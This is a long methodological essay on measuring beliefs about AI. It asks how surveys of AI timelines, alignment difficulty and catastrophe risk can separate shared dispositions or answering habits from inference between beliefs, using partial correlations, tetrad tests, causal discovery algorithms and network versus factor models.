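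The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so it does not show how much each contributed. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally perceive "1 in 20" as riskier than "5%". That could explain why people gave lower probabilities in the 1-in-X format, since a lower probability would express the same worry, but hardly why they were 600,000 times lower. The examples probably mattered more. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described a further survey in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). When the institute removed the lowest probabilities from the list of examples, several respondents chose the lowest one that remained. They may have had no particular number in mind and meant only that the risk was very low.

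People who know a policy area well can also give verbal answers that don't match their numerical ones. Karger recalled an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she had to be an optimist about extinction from AI. Asked whether that meant zero, she replied, in Karger's paraphrase, "Not zero. Maybe like 15%."

A change in the median alone does not create a correlation. If everyone had divided every estimate by 600,000, the distances between people's answers, measured in powers of ten, would not change. The format strengthens the correlation only if the same people shift their estimates much further than others on every question. The published medians do not show whether this happened.

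These results don't show how experts would respond, because as of September 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute had not tried the same comparison on experts or superforecasters. One of its employees, writing in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect in both groups, because most of the experts had already thought their views through and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but an effect a thousand times smaller would still change an estimate by a factor of 600.

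A habit of giving high or low numbers, whatever the question, is therefore a serious alternative explanation for why tournament participants with high estimates for AI risk also gave high estimates for biological and nuclear risks. Their answers varied enough for such a habit to have a large effect. Among nonzero answers, converted to annual risks, the median estimate for extinction was 0.029%. The 95th percentile was about 30 times higher, and the 5th percentile was more than 2,000 times lower. Some of this variation must reflect different beliefs, but it is hard to tell how the beliefs of someone who writes 1 in 8 million differ from those of someone who writes 1 in 800,000.

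Karger and colleagues found that the most worried participants were extreme only on long-run forecasts. This is some evidence against attributing the correlation to people's habits in choosing numbers, because those habits should affect short-run forecasts too. However, the long-run questions included many more events with very low probabilities, where such habits can affect answers most.

### The dispute over the scenario question

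A question's wording can also make it unclear what the answers measure. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute gave its panel of experts three scenarios for AI capabilities at the end of 2030, labelled slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the slow scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person around eight hours, and household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. Each expert forecast what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched reality. The institute at first reported the average forecasts as probabilities, including a 23% chance of rapid progress.

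Critics objected that the list had no option below "slow", and that the label might lead people to treat a good deal of progress as the minimum. One of the report's authors replied that anyone who expected less could still choose "slow" as the best match, and that some people thought AI had already reached the slow scenario.

Critics also pointed out that a forecast of votes is not a probability. An expert who is 51% sure that 30% of the panel will choose the slow scenario gives the same answer, 30%, as one who is 99% sure. Someone who sees a 51% chance of unmistakably rapid progress might answer 51% or 100%, depending on how they read the question. The author defended the format as a way to reward good forecasts on a question with no objective answer. The institute nevertheless changed its report to state that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario.

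A researcher who used these answers to measure T would probably underestimate its correlation with C. Different readings of the question add random error, and the lack of a lower option makes strong sceptics look the same as mild ones. The answers also partly measure what experts think of their colleagues' judgement.

### Corrections, and what they might remove

Asking about T and C on different occasions makes it harder for people to remember their earlier answers and match them. Podsakoff and colleagues compared 236 correlations from 33 meta-analyses. In three of the four types of relationship, correlations were 1.2 to 1.4 times as large when both answers came from the same occasion as when they came from different ones. In the fourth, they were slightly smaller. A gap of an hour makes little difference, but three weeks to a month makes a noticeable one. The Forecasting Research Institute's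 panel already has such a gap between its questions on timelines and on catastrophe. But a gap does not remove the effect of stable habits, such as agreeing or using tiny numbers, and a new AI model released in the meantime may change people's beliefs.

Another approach is to ask about each belief in several formats, for example as a probability and as a rating. If T and A correlate at 0.45 when both are probabilities but at 0.25 when one is a probability and the other a rating, the shared format may account for the 0.20 difference. This works only if the different formats don't share a bias, and Bozionelos and Simmering note that answers from different methods can have systematic errors in common.

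Marker questions resemble the survey's questions about AI in form but are unrelated in content, so any correlation between the two should come from habits of answering. If T and A correlate at 0.40 and marker questions indicate that habits alone would produce a correlation of 0.20, the partial correlation after adjusting for those habits is (0.40 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.25. Marker questions can't detect whether people adjust their answers about AI to be consistent with each other, because they aren't about AI.

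A researcher can also add a method factor, an unmeasured variable that influences every answer, to the statistical model and examine the correlations that remain. This requires no extra questions, but it performs badly. In simulations by Richardson and colleagues (2009), the technique was right only about 41% of the time about whether common method variance was present. Spector and colleagues found that if the variance comes from several sources, a model with a single method factor can produce larger errors than a model with none.

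Controlling for a method factor can also remove a real common cause of AI beliefs, because it captures whatever all the answers have in common, including any general factor of doom. Suppose that a pessimistic outlook contributes 0.20 to the correlation between every pair of answers and that response styles contribute 0.10. The method factor can absorb the whole 0.30, leading the researcher to conclude that the beliefs are unconnected. Bozionelos and Simmering warn more generally that variance labeled "method" may include something the measures truly share. Podsakoff and colleagues list a tendency to see the world in negative terms among the sources of bias. Treating this tendency as bias makes sense in a study of whether a bad manager causes low job satisfaction, but it would remove the effect being studied if the question is whether pessimism shapes beliefs about AI.

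Researchers can measure people's number habits separately by asking for forecasts with known answers. Karger suggested to Rodriguez and Harris that researchers ask for the probability of death by lightning or by a falling fridge, and compare which ways of asking produce the most accurate answers. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, a post about the tournament's follow-up work, explains that people usually treat a tiny probability as zero but overestimate it when asked to think about it, so accuracy may depend on the way of asking. An experiment led by Pavel Atanasov had collected forecasts from a few hundred people by September 2024, and some ways of asking seemed to produce more accurate answers.

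The same questions could help separate pessimism from a habit of using very low or very high numbers if they included rare but harmless events, such as a random newborn becoming president. Someone who uses tiny numbers for everything will underestimate the chances of both the presidency and the lightning death. A pessimist will overestimate the chance of the lightning death but has no reason to overestimate that of the presidency. If forecasts about AI still correlate after controlling for answers about the harmless events, but not after controlling for answers about the harmful ones, pessimism is a better explanation than the number habit.

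## Can a single survey show which belief depends on which?

Suppose that, after researchers have dealt with answering habits as well as they can, people who expect advanced AI soon (T) still tend to think that alignment is hard (A) and that catastrophe is likely (C). The survey then gives three correlations: T with A, T with C, and A with C. A shared disposition or inference in either direction could produce any one of them, but these explanations predict different relationships among the three.

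The test is the partial correlation between T and A with C fixed, which is roughly the correlation among people who give the same estimate of catastrophe. If T and A each correlate with C at r, the formula for partial correlation simplifies to

r(T,A given C) = [r(T,A) − r²] / (1 − r²)

### Three patterns

In forward inference, people derive their estimate of catastrophe (C) from how soon they expect AI (T) and how hard they think alignment is (A). If T and A are uncorrelated and each correlates with C at 0.6, the partial correlation between T and A, controlling for C, is (0 − 0.36) / (1 − 0.36) = −0.56. Among people with the same estimate of catastrophe, those who expect AI later tend to think alignment is harder, because something other than timelines has to account for their worry.

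In reverse inference, T and A both follow from C. If each correlates with C at 0.7, they correlate with each other at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The numerator of the formula is then 0.49 − 0.49, so the partial correlation between T and A, controlling for C, is zero. C screens off T from A, just as the tainted food screened off one actor's illness from the other's.

If the common cause is a shared disposition D, the survey has not measured it. Suppose each belief correlates with D at 0.7 (the belief's *loading* on D). Every pair of beliefs then correlates at 0.49, and the partial correlation between T and A given C is (0.49 − 0.24) / (1 − 0.24) = 0.33. Fixing C removes only part of their correlation because C measures D imperfectly.

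| Account | T with A | T with C, A with C | T with A, given C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward inference, unrelated premises | 0 | 0.60 | −0.56 |
| Reverse inference | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Shared disposition | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.33 |

Group membership or a response style produces the same pattern as a disposition. Mutual adjustment, in which T and A each affect C and C affects each of them, is hard to tell from reverse inference. If all four effects have a strength of 0.3, and the other influences on the three beliefs are independent and equally large, then T and A correlate at 0.27, and their partial correlation controlling for C is −0.08.

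The negative partial correlation is the most distinctive of these results, but forward inference produces it only if the premises are unrelated or weakly related. The premises will correlate if people think short timelines make alignment harder by leaving less time for research. If T and A correlate at 0.36 and each correlates with C at 0.6, the partial correlation between T and A, controlling for C, is zero. Reverse inference would produce the same three correlations if T and A each correlated with C at 0.6. A clearly negative partial correlation would therefore be good evidence that people infer C from both premises, but its absence is weak evidence that they don't.

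The choice of respondents can also distort the pattern. People who work on AI safety mostly have high estimates of catastrophe, so surveying only them partly holds C constant. In the forward inference example, T and A are unrelated in the whole population. If the beliefs are normally distributed and a researcher surveys only the half of the population with the highest estimates of catastrophe, T and A correlate at −0.30. Surveying a single community avoids the correlation that comes from pooling communities, but it can create this one.

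### What happens when the survey measures C badly

The calculations so far assume that answers about C contain no random error. In Podsakoff and colleagues' averages, random error accounts for a third of the variance in survey answers. This implies a reliability (the share of variance that is not random error) of about 0.67.

If C has a reliability of 0.7 in the reverse inference example, and T and A are measured perfectly, random error reduces the correlation of each premise with C from 0.70 to 0.70 × √0.7 = 0.59. The correlation between T and A stays at 0.49, so the partial correlation becomes (0.49 − 0.34) / (1 − 0.34) = 0.22. It is not zero because people who give the same answer about catastrophe still differ in what they believe about it, and these differences affect both T and A.

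Sorjonen, Melin and Ingre (2020), in *Accounting for Expected Adjusted Effect*, give a general formula for this, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman published in 1965. Applied to reverse inference, it gives:

| Reliability of C | T with A, given C |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 0.70 | 0.22 |
| 0.49 | 0.33 |

At a reliability of 0.49, reverse inference and the shared disposition both make every pair of measures correlate at 0.49. Because the two accounts predict the same data, surveying more people would not show which is correct.

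Geneticists have the same problem when they ask whether a gene variant affects a trait by changing the level of some protein. Gastonguay, Keele and Churchill (2023), in *The trouble with triples*, show that when the middle variable is measured with error, a chain or a fork of three variables fits the data no better than a single hidden factor behind all three. They simulated 100,000 data sets for each of three causal structures and had a standard statistical method choose among them. The method was right about 62% of the time with 200 observations, and never more than 65% of the time even with 5,000. It always left out the direct link between the two variables with the weakest correlation. If a survey measured C much worse than T and A, the method could therefore put T or A in the middle, even if people had derived both from C.

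Larger samples can make mistakes more likely. In the example with a partial correlation of 0.22, a researcher with 111 respondents would wrongly reject reverse inference about 65% of the time, and one with 500 respondents would do so almost every time. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) reports error rates close to 100% in some simulations of this kind.

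They also found that errors were most common at moderate reliability, which would suggest that a very unreliable measure is safer. That pattern can arise when all the measures become unreliable together, because the correlation to be explained then shrinks too. *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* allows the measures to differ in reliability and finds that the pattern is an artefact. If only C becomes less reliable, the spurious partial correlation keeps growing, as in the table above.

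A researcher who knows the reliability of C can correct for it. It also helps to calculate how unreliable C would have to be for reverse inference to explain the whole correlation between T and A. This is

r(T,C) × r(A,C) / r(T,A)

using the correlations in the survey. If all three are 0.49, the answer is 0.49. Should a repeat survey a few days later show that the reliability of C is really 0.8, reverse inference alone cannot explain the data. The formula still works if answers about T and A contain random error, because that error cancels out.

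However, the researcher has to know the reliability fairly precisely. In the example where the true reliability is 0.7, assuming 0.8 gives a corrected partial correlation of 0.11, and assuming 0.6 gives −0.19. *An Upper Bound for Random Measurement Error in Causal Discovery* (2018) proposes carrying this uncertainty through to the partial correlations and reporting them as a range.

Sampling error adds to the problem. With 111 respondents, as in Field's survey, a partial correlation has a standard error of about 0.10. A shared disposition produces a partial correlation of 0.33, while reverse inference produces 0.22 when C has a reliability of 0.7. A sample of 111 is large enough to distinguish 0.33 from zero, but not from 0.22. Distinguishing 0.33 from 0.22 would take about 600 respondents, even if the researcher knew the reliability exactly.

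### Tetrad tests on four beliefs

If a survey measures only three beliefs, a single hidden factor can reproduce almost any set of positive correlations among them, because the model has three loadings to fit three correlations. With four beliefs, the model has only four loadings to fit six correlations, so the survey can show that one common factor doesn't fit.

The psychologist Charles Spearman used this fact in the early twentieth century to argue for general intelligence. He had pupils' results in classics, French, English and mathematics, and asked whether a single ability could explain why they correlated. As Ying, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A generalized tetrad constraint for testing conditional independence given a latent variable*, explain, one common factor with straight-line effects makes three products equal:

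r12 × r34 = r13 × r24 = r14 × r23

Each product splits the four measures into two pairs. If the loadings are a, b, c and d, then r12 = ab, r34 = cd, and so on, so every product equals abcd.

For AI, the four beliefs might be that advanced AI is coming soon (1), that alignment research will not finish in time (2), that catastrophe is likely (3), and that governments should pause AI development (4). In one hypothetical model, a single disposition produces all four, with loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. In another, people infer each belief from the one before it (1 → 2 → 3 → 4), and neighbouring beliefs correlate at 0.7. Beliefs two steps apart then correlate at 0.49, and the first and last at 0.34.

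| | r12 × r34 | r13 × r24 | r14 × r23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One disposition | 0.72 × 0.42 = 0.30 | 0.63 × 0.48 = 0.30 | 0.54 × 0.56 = 0.30 |
| Chain of inference | 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49 | 0.49 × 0.49 = 0.24 | 0.34 × 0.70 = 0.24 |

The chain makes only two of the products equal. Unlike the partial correlation, this test still works when there is random measurement error. Each product includes every belief exactly once, so error shrinks all three in the same proportion. If each question has a reliability of 0.7, the chain gives products of 0.24, 0.12 and 0.12, so two are still equal.

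The differences become harder to detect. With 111 respondents, the gap between 0.49 and 0.24 is about four and a half standard errors, but the gap between 0.24 and 0.12 is only a little over two. A researcher would miss the smaller gap about a third of the time.

Passing the test does not prove that a disposition causes the beliefs. If people form belief C first and infer the other three from it, the three products are also equal, because C is the common factor. A response style that affects all four answers would also make the products equal.

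Failing the test does not prove a chain either. *Learning Measurement Models for Unobserved Variables* (2012) lists the patterns that different hidden causes produce. If one hidden cause affects two of the measures and another affects the other two, only two of the products are equal, as in a chain. For example, one outlook might shape people's views about technology while a second, related outlook shapes their views about institutions.

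The test also assumes that effects are linear, and Ying and colleagues show that when they are not, it can reject a single common factor that exists. In a simple version of their example, a disposition affects all four beliefs, but its effect on two of them gets stronger at higher levels. The products (here of covariances, which are correlations before standardising) can then be 1.5, 1 and 1, which looks like a chain. Such curved effects are plausible for AI, since a slightly gloomy person might still give catastrophe a probability near zero while a very gloomy one says 50%.

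Ying and colleagues developed a version of the test that allows for curved relationships. They applied it to World Values Survey answers about how justifiable people find four dishonest behaviours. The answers were consistent with a single common factor, which they interpret as honesty.

Researchers can also use tetrads to study the beliefs behind error-prone answers. By testing many sets of four questions, an algorithm can sort the questions into groups that share a hidden cause, and then look for arrows between the hidden causes. This approach assumes that each question measures only one hidden variable and that each hidden variable has at least three questions. *Score-Based Causal Discovery of Latent Variable Causal Models* (2026) keeps these assumptions but, instead of testing tetrads, scores candidate diagrams on how well they account for the data and searches for the best one. With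 either method, a survey about T, A and C would need at least nine questions, three for each belief. Field's survey has nine statements, but they cover many more than three beliefs.

Averaging the answers to three questions about C would help even without the algorithm. If each question has a reliability of 0.7 and their errors are independent, the average has a reliability of about 0.88, and the spurious partial correlation under reverse inference falls from 0.22 to 0.11.

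### How algorithms search for arrow diagrams

Causal discovery algorithms use this kind of reasoning to work out which arrow diagrams fit a set of data. *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models* (Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes, 2019) describes one of the oldest, the PC algorithm, with an example that transfers easily to AI. Suppose people infer C from T and A, which are unrelated, and then decide from C whether to support a pause in AI development (P). The true diagram is T → C ← A, plus C → P. The algorithm is given only the data and proceeds as follows.

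1. It connects every pair of beliefs with a line, which makes six lines.
2. It removes the line between any two beliefs that don't correlate. T and A don't, so their line goes.
3. It removes the line between any two beliefs that stop correlating when it fixes a third belief connected to one of them. T and A both correlate with P, but only through C, so the lines T–P and A–P go when it fixes C.
4. It repeats this while fixing two beliefs at a time, then three, and so on. In this example no more lines go.
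5. It looks for two unconnected beliefs that both connect to a third. If it did not have to fix the third belief to separate them, it points both arrows at the third. T and A never correlated in the first place, so this gives T → C ← A.
6. It fills in any arrows that follow from the ones it has. The line C–P must point to P, because P → C would make T and P uncorrelated.

The algorithm has now recovered the whole diagram, but it cannot do so if people reason backwards, from likely catastrophe to short timelines and hard alignment (T ← C → A). In that case, T and A correlate, and holding C fixed removes the correlation. The algorithm can then recover the lines T–C and C–A but not the direction of the arrows, because T → C → A and A → C → T fit the data equally well. In A → C → T, a person infers likely catastrophe from hard alignment, and then short timelines from likely catastrophe.

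Ni, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Causal Structural Modeling of Survey Questionnaires via a Bootstrapped Ordinal Bayesian Network*, count 25 possible loop-free diagrams for three variables. Tests of this kind can narrow the 25 to these three but no further, even with unlimited data. Ni and colleagues warn that many programs nevertheless print a single diagram, chosen arbitrarily from several that fit equally well.

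The PC algorithm also relies on strong assumptions. One is that there are no loops, which rules out mutual adjustment. Another, *faithfulness*, is that effects do not cancel out. Suppose short timelines make catastrophe more likely by leaving less time to prepare, but also make it less likely because they go with a slower takeoff. If the two effects are equally large, T and C don't correlate, and the algorithm's output shows no effect of T on C.

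The most serious assumption here is that the survey has measured every common cause. If an unmeasured disposition causes T, A and C, holding one belief fixed never removes the correlation between the other two. The algorithm then keeps all three lines and treats them as direct effects, although none of the beliefs affects another. Six diagrams fit this result, one for each order of the three beliefs.

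### FCI and hidden causes

The Fast Causal Inference (FCI) algorithm drops this last assumption. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026), a survey of these methods, explains that FCI also allows for selection bias, which would arise if the sample were made up of people who assign a high probability to catastrophe. FCI still needs faithfulness and correct decisions about which correlations are zero.

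FCI removes lines in much the same way as PC, but marks the end of a line with a small circle when the data don't determine whether an arrowhead belongs there. A line with an arrowhead at both ends means the two variables have a hidden common cause. If the data contain only T, A and C and all three remain correlated, FCI puts a circle at both ends of every line, and the result gives no information about direction.

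We can learn more from a single survey if it also asks about things that directly influence only one of the beliefs. Suppose that using AI coding agents at work shortens people's timelines (T), and that reading about failed alignment experiments makes them think alignment is harder (A). In the data, use of coding agents correlates with T but not with A, reading correlates with A but not with T, and the two influences are unrelated. If T and A still correlate, FCI infers that they have a hidden common cause. If T affected A, people who use coding agents would also think alignment is harder, and if A affected T, people who read about the experiments would also have shorter timelines.

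This is probably the most promising design for a single survey. It relies on correlations that should be zero even when nothing is held constant, so random error in C does not matter. But it requires influences that affect only one belief, which are hard to find. For example, someone who reads about failed experiments may also read forecasts of when AGI will arrive.

FCI also needs a large sample. If using coding agents correlates with T at 0.3, and T correlates with A at 0.5 because T affects A, then using coding agents correlates with A at only 0.15. Detecting that correlation 80% of the time takes about 350 respondents. With 111, a researcher would usually miss it, and FCI could then report a hidden common cause when respondents had actually inferred A from T.

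### LiNGAM and the shape of the data

Correlations are the same in both directions, but other features of the data may differ. LiNGAM (linear non-Gaussian acyclic model) uses these features to find the direction of an effect between just two variables. A researcher predicts each variable from the other with a straight line and examines the errors. The errors are independent of the predictor when the cause is used to predict the effect, but usually not the other way around.

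Suppose that T is the sum of C and some other influence, each of which is −1 or +1 with equal probability. T is then −2, 0 or +2. Predicting T from C leaves an error of −1 or +1, whatever C is. The best straight-line prediction of C from T is T/2, which has an error of zero when T is −2 or +2, but −1 or +1 when T is 0. The size of this error depends on T, so the researcher can conclude that C affects T.

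This difference between the directions disappears if C and the other influence are both normally distributed. LiNGAM therefore assumes that at most one of the influences is normal. It also assumes that effects are linear and that there are no causal loops or hidden common causes. Glymour and colleagues argue that exactly normal data are rare, but that the direction gets harder to find as the data get closer to normal.

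Survey data pose other difficulties. Glymour and colleagues note that turning continuous values into a few categories, as a five-point scale does, can destroy the features that reveal causal direction. *Causal Discovery in the Presence of Measurement Error* (2017) shows that measurement error can mislead both methods like PC, by changing which partial correlations are zero, and LiNGAM, by making the regression errors depend on the predictor even when the effect is regressed on the cause. LiNGAM may also give different answers depending on the scale used for estimates of catastrophe, because a linear effect on the percentage is curved on a logarithmic scale.

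Ni and colleagues offer an alternative method for questionnaire data that uses the ranking of the answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". It assumes a particular statistical form for how one answer depends on others, and under that form even T ← C → A and T → C → A fit the data differently. In simulations with ten five-point questions, it recovered the true diagram when the sample was large enough, while the PC algorithm could not get below four errors. But the method assumes no hidden common causes, so it can't test for a shared disposition. Ni and colleagues recommend it for generating hypotheses and say that confirming them requires an intervention.

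### Applications to surveys of attitudes

Ni and colleagues tried their method on a questionnaire about symptoms of obsessive-compulsive disorder and depression. The method drew an arrow from distress over obsessions to sadness, which agrees with studies in which the obsessive symptoms often came first. There is no outside evidence about which beliefs about AI usually come first.

Surveys can reveal more when researchers compare populations. In *Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains*, Garg, Stettler and colleagues (2026) look for hidden causes that work in much the same way everywhere, with only a few differences between populations. They compared countries using World Values Survey data from 2017 to 2022, and their results suggested that economic hardship and demographics affect cultural conservatism. In data on political opinions in the United States, they found mostly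 a single dimension that matched the divide between the parties.

The same idea could help with AI. Suppose machine learning researchers and professional forecasters infer C from T and A in the same way, and differ only in their timelines. People with the same T and A will then have the same average C in both groups, but people with the same C will have a different average T in each group. If people instead infer T from C, and the groups differ only in C, people with the same C will have the same average T in both groups. The comparison fails if the groups differ in too many ways, as safety researchers and other academics may well.

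No published study appears to have applied causal discovery to beliefs about timelines, alignment and catastrophe. Field's network consists of plain correlations, and *Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence in Nursing and Associated Factors*, a study of Chinese nurses, uses partial correlations but does not infer causal direction. Two other studies from China do infer causal direction, but for other attitudes to AI.

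The closer of the two is *Depression and Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Among Chinese University Students* (Jin, Wu and Jin, 2026), which surveyed 1,610 students. Its diagram has an arrow from fatigue to anxiety about falling behind in AI. To check the arrow's stability, Jin, Wu and Jin drew 10,000 new samples from their data and repeated the analysis on each. A link between the two appeared in 90% of the samples, but it pointed from fatigue to anxiety in only 55%, when chance would give 50%. They accepted any direction that reached 51%, and they state that the arrows are not evidence of causal order. A survey the size of Field's is unlikely to settle the direction of an arrow when one of 1,610 people could not.

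*Factors Associated With the Level of Trust in Health Information Robots* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses survey responses from 30,054 people. Its diagram has arrows from agreeableness (a personality trait) and education to trust in AI systems that answer health questions. These directions are plausible because most adults finish their education before they form a view on such systems. The diagram does not show whether one belief about AI leads to another.

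More often, researchers assume which variable affects which and estimate only how strong the effects are. *The influence of college students' AI literacy on perceived usefulness* fits a model in which students' knowledge of AI affects how useful they find it through their anxiety about AI and their trust in it. The paper's published correlations can be used to try the methods above on real attitudes to AI.

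Among humanities and social science students, anxiety correlates with trust at −0.57, trust with usefulness at 0.74, and anxiety with usefulness at −0.49. Controlling for trust weakens the correlation between anxiety and usefulness to −0.12. Among natural science students, it weakens from −0.55 to −0.23. Trust would account for all of the correlation if its measure had a reliability of 0.86 in the first group and 0.76 in the second, both ordinary for a questionnaire scale. The data are therefore equally consistent with anxiety affecting usefulness through trust, usefulness affecting anxiety through trust, and trust affecting both.

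Adding knowledge of AI as a fourth measure allows a tetrad test, which splits the four measures into two pairs in each of the three possible ways and multiplies the two pairs' correlations. If one common cause explained all the correlations, the three products would be equal. Ignoring signs, they are 0.36, 0.29 and 0.36 for the humanities and social science students, and 0.35, 0.32 and 0.38 for the natural science students. For the humanities and social science students, a pure chain from knowledge through anxiety and trust to usefulness would give 0.36, 0.12 and 0.12. The real products are much closer to equal, so a general attitude for or against AI fits better than the chain, although with 200 students the gap between 0.29 and 0.36 would already be about two standard errors. All four scores come from the same questionnaire, so some of what looks like a general attitude may be a habit of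 answering questions in a certain way.

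## Do network models and factor models of belief predict different things?

A single common factor fits those students' attitudes to AI fairly well, but beliefs that influence each other can produce much the same correlations. Psychologists have debated these two explanations for about twenty years, first for intelligence and mental illness and more recently for political beliefs.

### Hidden factors and networks

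In a factor model, a hidden variable causes people's answers, and the answers do not affect each other. Spearman's general intelligence is one such variable, and a shared disposition behind beliefs about AI would be another.

A network model explains correlations by the variables' effects on each other, without the hidden variable. Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006 that mental abilities correlate because they help each other develop. For example, a better short-term memory lets a child use new strategies, and using them improves the child's memory. Denny Borsboom and others applied the idea to mental disorders. Insomnia harms concentration, poor concentration causes worry, and worry causes more insomnia, so the symptoms of depression may occur together without any underlying disease.

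In 2016, Jonas Dalege and colleagues described attitudes as networks of feelings, judgements and behaviours that influence each other. Mark Brandt extended the approach to whole political outlooks. Brandt and Sleegers (2021), in *Evaluating Belief System Networks as a Theory of Political Belief System Dynamics*, argue that a theory of belief systems must include causal connections between the parts and allow for outside influences. The network approach is a mathematical version of mutual adjustment.

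Researchers draw these networks as dots joined by lines, where each dot is a belief. For numerical answers, they usually use a *Gaussian graphical model*, in which the weight of a line is the partial correlation between two beliefs with all other beliefs in the network held fixed. A missing line means one belief gives no further information about the other once the rest are known.

For yes-or-no answers they use the *Ising model*, which physicists developed to explain magnetism. Each particle in a magnet points up or down, and neighbouring particles tend to line up. In the psychological version, each answer x is +1 for yes or −1 for no. Each belief has its own leaning δ towards yes or no, and each pair of beliefs has a connection of strength σ. The probability of a set of answers is proportional to

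exp(sum of δᵢxᵢ over all beliefs + sum of σᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ over all pairs)

A positive σ makes two beliefs more likely to match.

### Why a good fit does not settle the question

Suppose one outlook produces four beliefs, each with a loading of 0.7. Every pair then correlates at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. When all correlations equal r, the partial correlation between two beliefs with k others fixed is r / (1 + kr). With the other two beliefs fixed, the partial correlation is 0.49 / 1.98, or about 0.25.

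A Gaussian network fitted to these data will have six lines of equal weight, one between each pair of the four beliefs, as if the beliefs reinforced each other. The network fits perfectly even though no belief affects any other. The lines remain because the beliefs measure the outlook imperfectly.

The lines get weaker as the number of beliefs grows. With ten beliefs and the same loadings, each partial correlation is only 0.10. Common software for estimating networks sets the weakest lines to zero to keep the diagram simple. In a small sample, it may remove some lines and keep others by chance, making a single outlook look like selective connections between beliefs.

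The same problem arises with yes-or-no answers. For two beliefs, "advanced AI comes soon" and "alignment is hard", with no leaning either way and a connection of σ = 0.5, the Ising model predicts that 37% of people will answer yes to both, 37% will answer no to both, and 13% will give each of the two mixed combinations. The same percentages result if the beliefs don't affect each other, but half of the population has a gloomy outlook and answers yes to each question with probability 0.84, while the other half does so with probability 0.16.

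Kruis and Maris (2016), in *Three representations of the Ising model*, prove a general version of this result and add a third explanation, in which the correlation comes from how people enter the data. The two beliefs in the example could be independent in the population, and respondents would still show the same percentages if people whose answers match were 2.7 times as likely to take part in the survey as people whose answers don't. This could happen if people with a clear overall view of AI, whether hopeful or gloomy, are more eager to answer questions about it. Kruis and Maris conclude that the three explanations are interpretations of the same model.

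To turn a network into a hidden variable, they use an identity that the mathematician Mark Kac applied to magnets in the 1960s:

exp(a²) = (1/√π) × ∫ exp(2aθ − θ²) dθ

If all the connections in an Ising network are equally strong, their combined effect depends only on the square of the sum of the answers. Let a be proportional to that sum, scaled so that the connections contribute a factor of e^(a²) to the probability of a set of answers. This factor can be rewritten as an integral over a new variable θ: e^(a²) = (1/√π) ∫ e^(2aθ − θ²) dθ. On the left, squaring a multiplies the answers by each other, which represents their mutual influence. On the right, a is not squared, so for any given θ the expression splits into a separate factor for each belief. The answers are therefore independent given θ, as they would be if θ were a hidden common cause. But θ came from rewriting the equation, so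 its appearance is no evidence that anything in people's minds corresponds to it.

If the connections differ in strength, the equivalent model may need several hidden variables. *Network Psychometrics* (Epskamp, Maris and colleagues, 2016) describes this link between the Ising model and the multidimensional models that psychologists use to analyse test answers.

### What a single factor rules out

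The general equivalence matters less when the competing theories are specific. Reproducing a network of ten beliefs with some lines missing can require nine hidden factors, with loadings that depend on each other in ways nobody can interpret. People who suspect a general factor of doom have a single factor in mind, and a single-factor model makes predictions that need not hold in a network with missing lines.

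Holland and Rosenbaum proved in 1986 that if one factor produces all the answers, holding the other answers constant cannot reduce the correlation between two of them to zero or reverse its sign. Nor can it make the correlation stronger. All three can happen in a network with missing lines, such as one where people infer C from two weakly related premises, T and A. If T and A correlate at 0.2 and each correlates with C at 0.6, the partial correlation between T and A given C is −0.25, which one factor could not produce.

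The *partial correlation likelihood test* uses these differences to compare the two models:

1. For every pair of answers, compute the correlation and the partial correlation with all other answers fixed. Count the share of pairs whose partial correlation has the opposite sign or is stronger.
2. Find the single-factor model and the network with missing lines that best fit the data.
3. Simulate many data sets from each model and compute the same share in each.
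4. Choose the model whose simulations more often produce the share found in the real data.

In simulations with ten measures, the test correctly identified a network 43% of the time with 200 respondents, 83% with 500 and 94% with 2,000. It correctly identified a single factor 80% to 90% of the time at every sample size. With five measures, it correctly identified a network only 61% of the time, even with 2,000 respondents.

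Researchers applied the test to a nine-question procrastination scale that psychologists had thought measured a single trait. Among 414 people, the observed share had a probability of 0.246 under the network model and 0.020 under the single-factor model, making it about 12 times as likely under the network model.

Field's survey has nine statements too, but 111 respondents are too few for the test to detect a network reliably, and random error in the answers would make this harder. If the network model fit clearly better, that would count against a pure general factor of doom. It would not show that beliefs influence each other in both directions, since one-way inference also leaves some lines missing from the network. Several hidden factors might fit the data as well.

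### What happens when one belief changes

The two models' predictions differ much more when something changes a belief from outside. If new evidence raised one of the four beliefs in the earlier example, each with a loading of 0.7, by one standard deviation and kept it there without affecting the general outlook, the factor model would predict no change in the other three.

In the network, each belief settles at 0.2475 times the sum of the other three. (This is the partial correlation of about 0.25 before rounding.) The new evidence therefore raises each of the other beliefs by about 0.25 at first. These three beliefs also influence each other, so they go on rising, to 0.37 in the second round and 0.43 in the third. If x is the level at which they settle, then

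x = 0.2475 × (1 + 2x), so x = 0.49

In a network of mutual influence, raising one belief eventually changes the others, on average, by the amount their original correlations with it predict. They end up where they would be, on average, in people who already held that belief as strongly. In the factor model, a person's stronger belief is evidence about their outlook, and so about their other beliefs, but raising that belief does not change the others.

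The prediction of 0.49 assumes that people have had time to adjust and that influence is equally strong in both directions, but partial correlations don't show whether either is true. If the target belief depends on the other three but does not affect them, changing it won't change them, even though the network diagram looks the same as it would if influence were mutual. Finding no spillover is therefore evidence against mutual influence, but it does not rule out every network.

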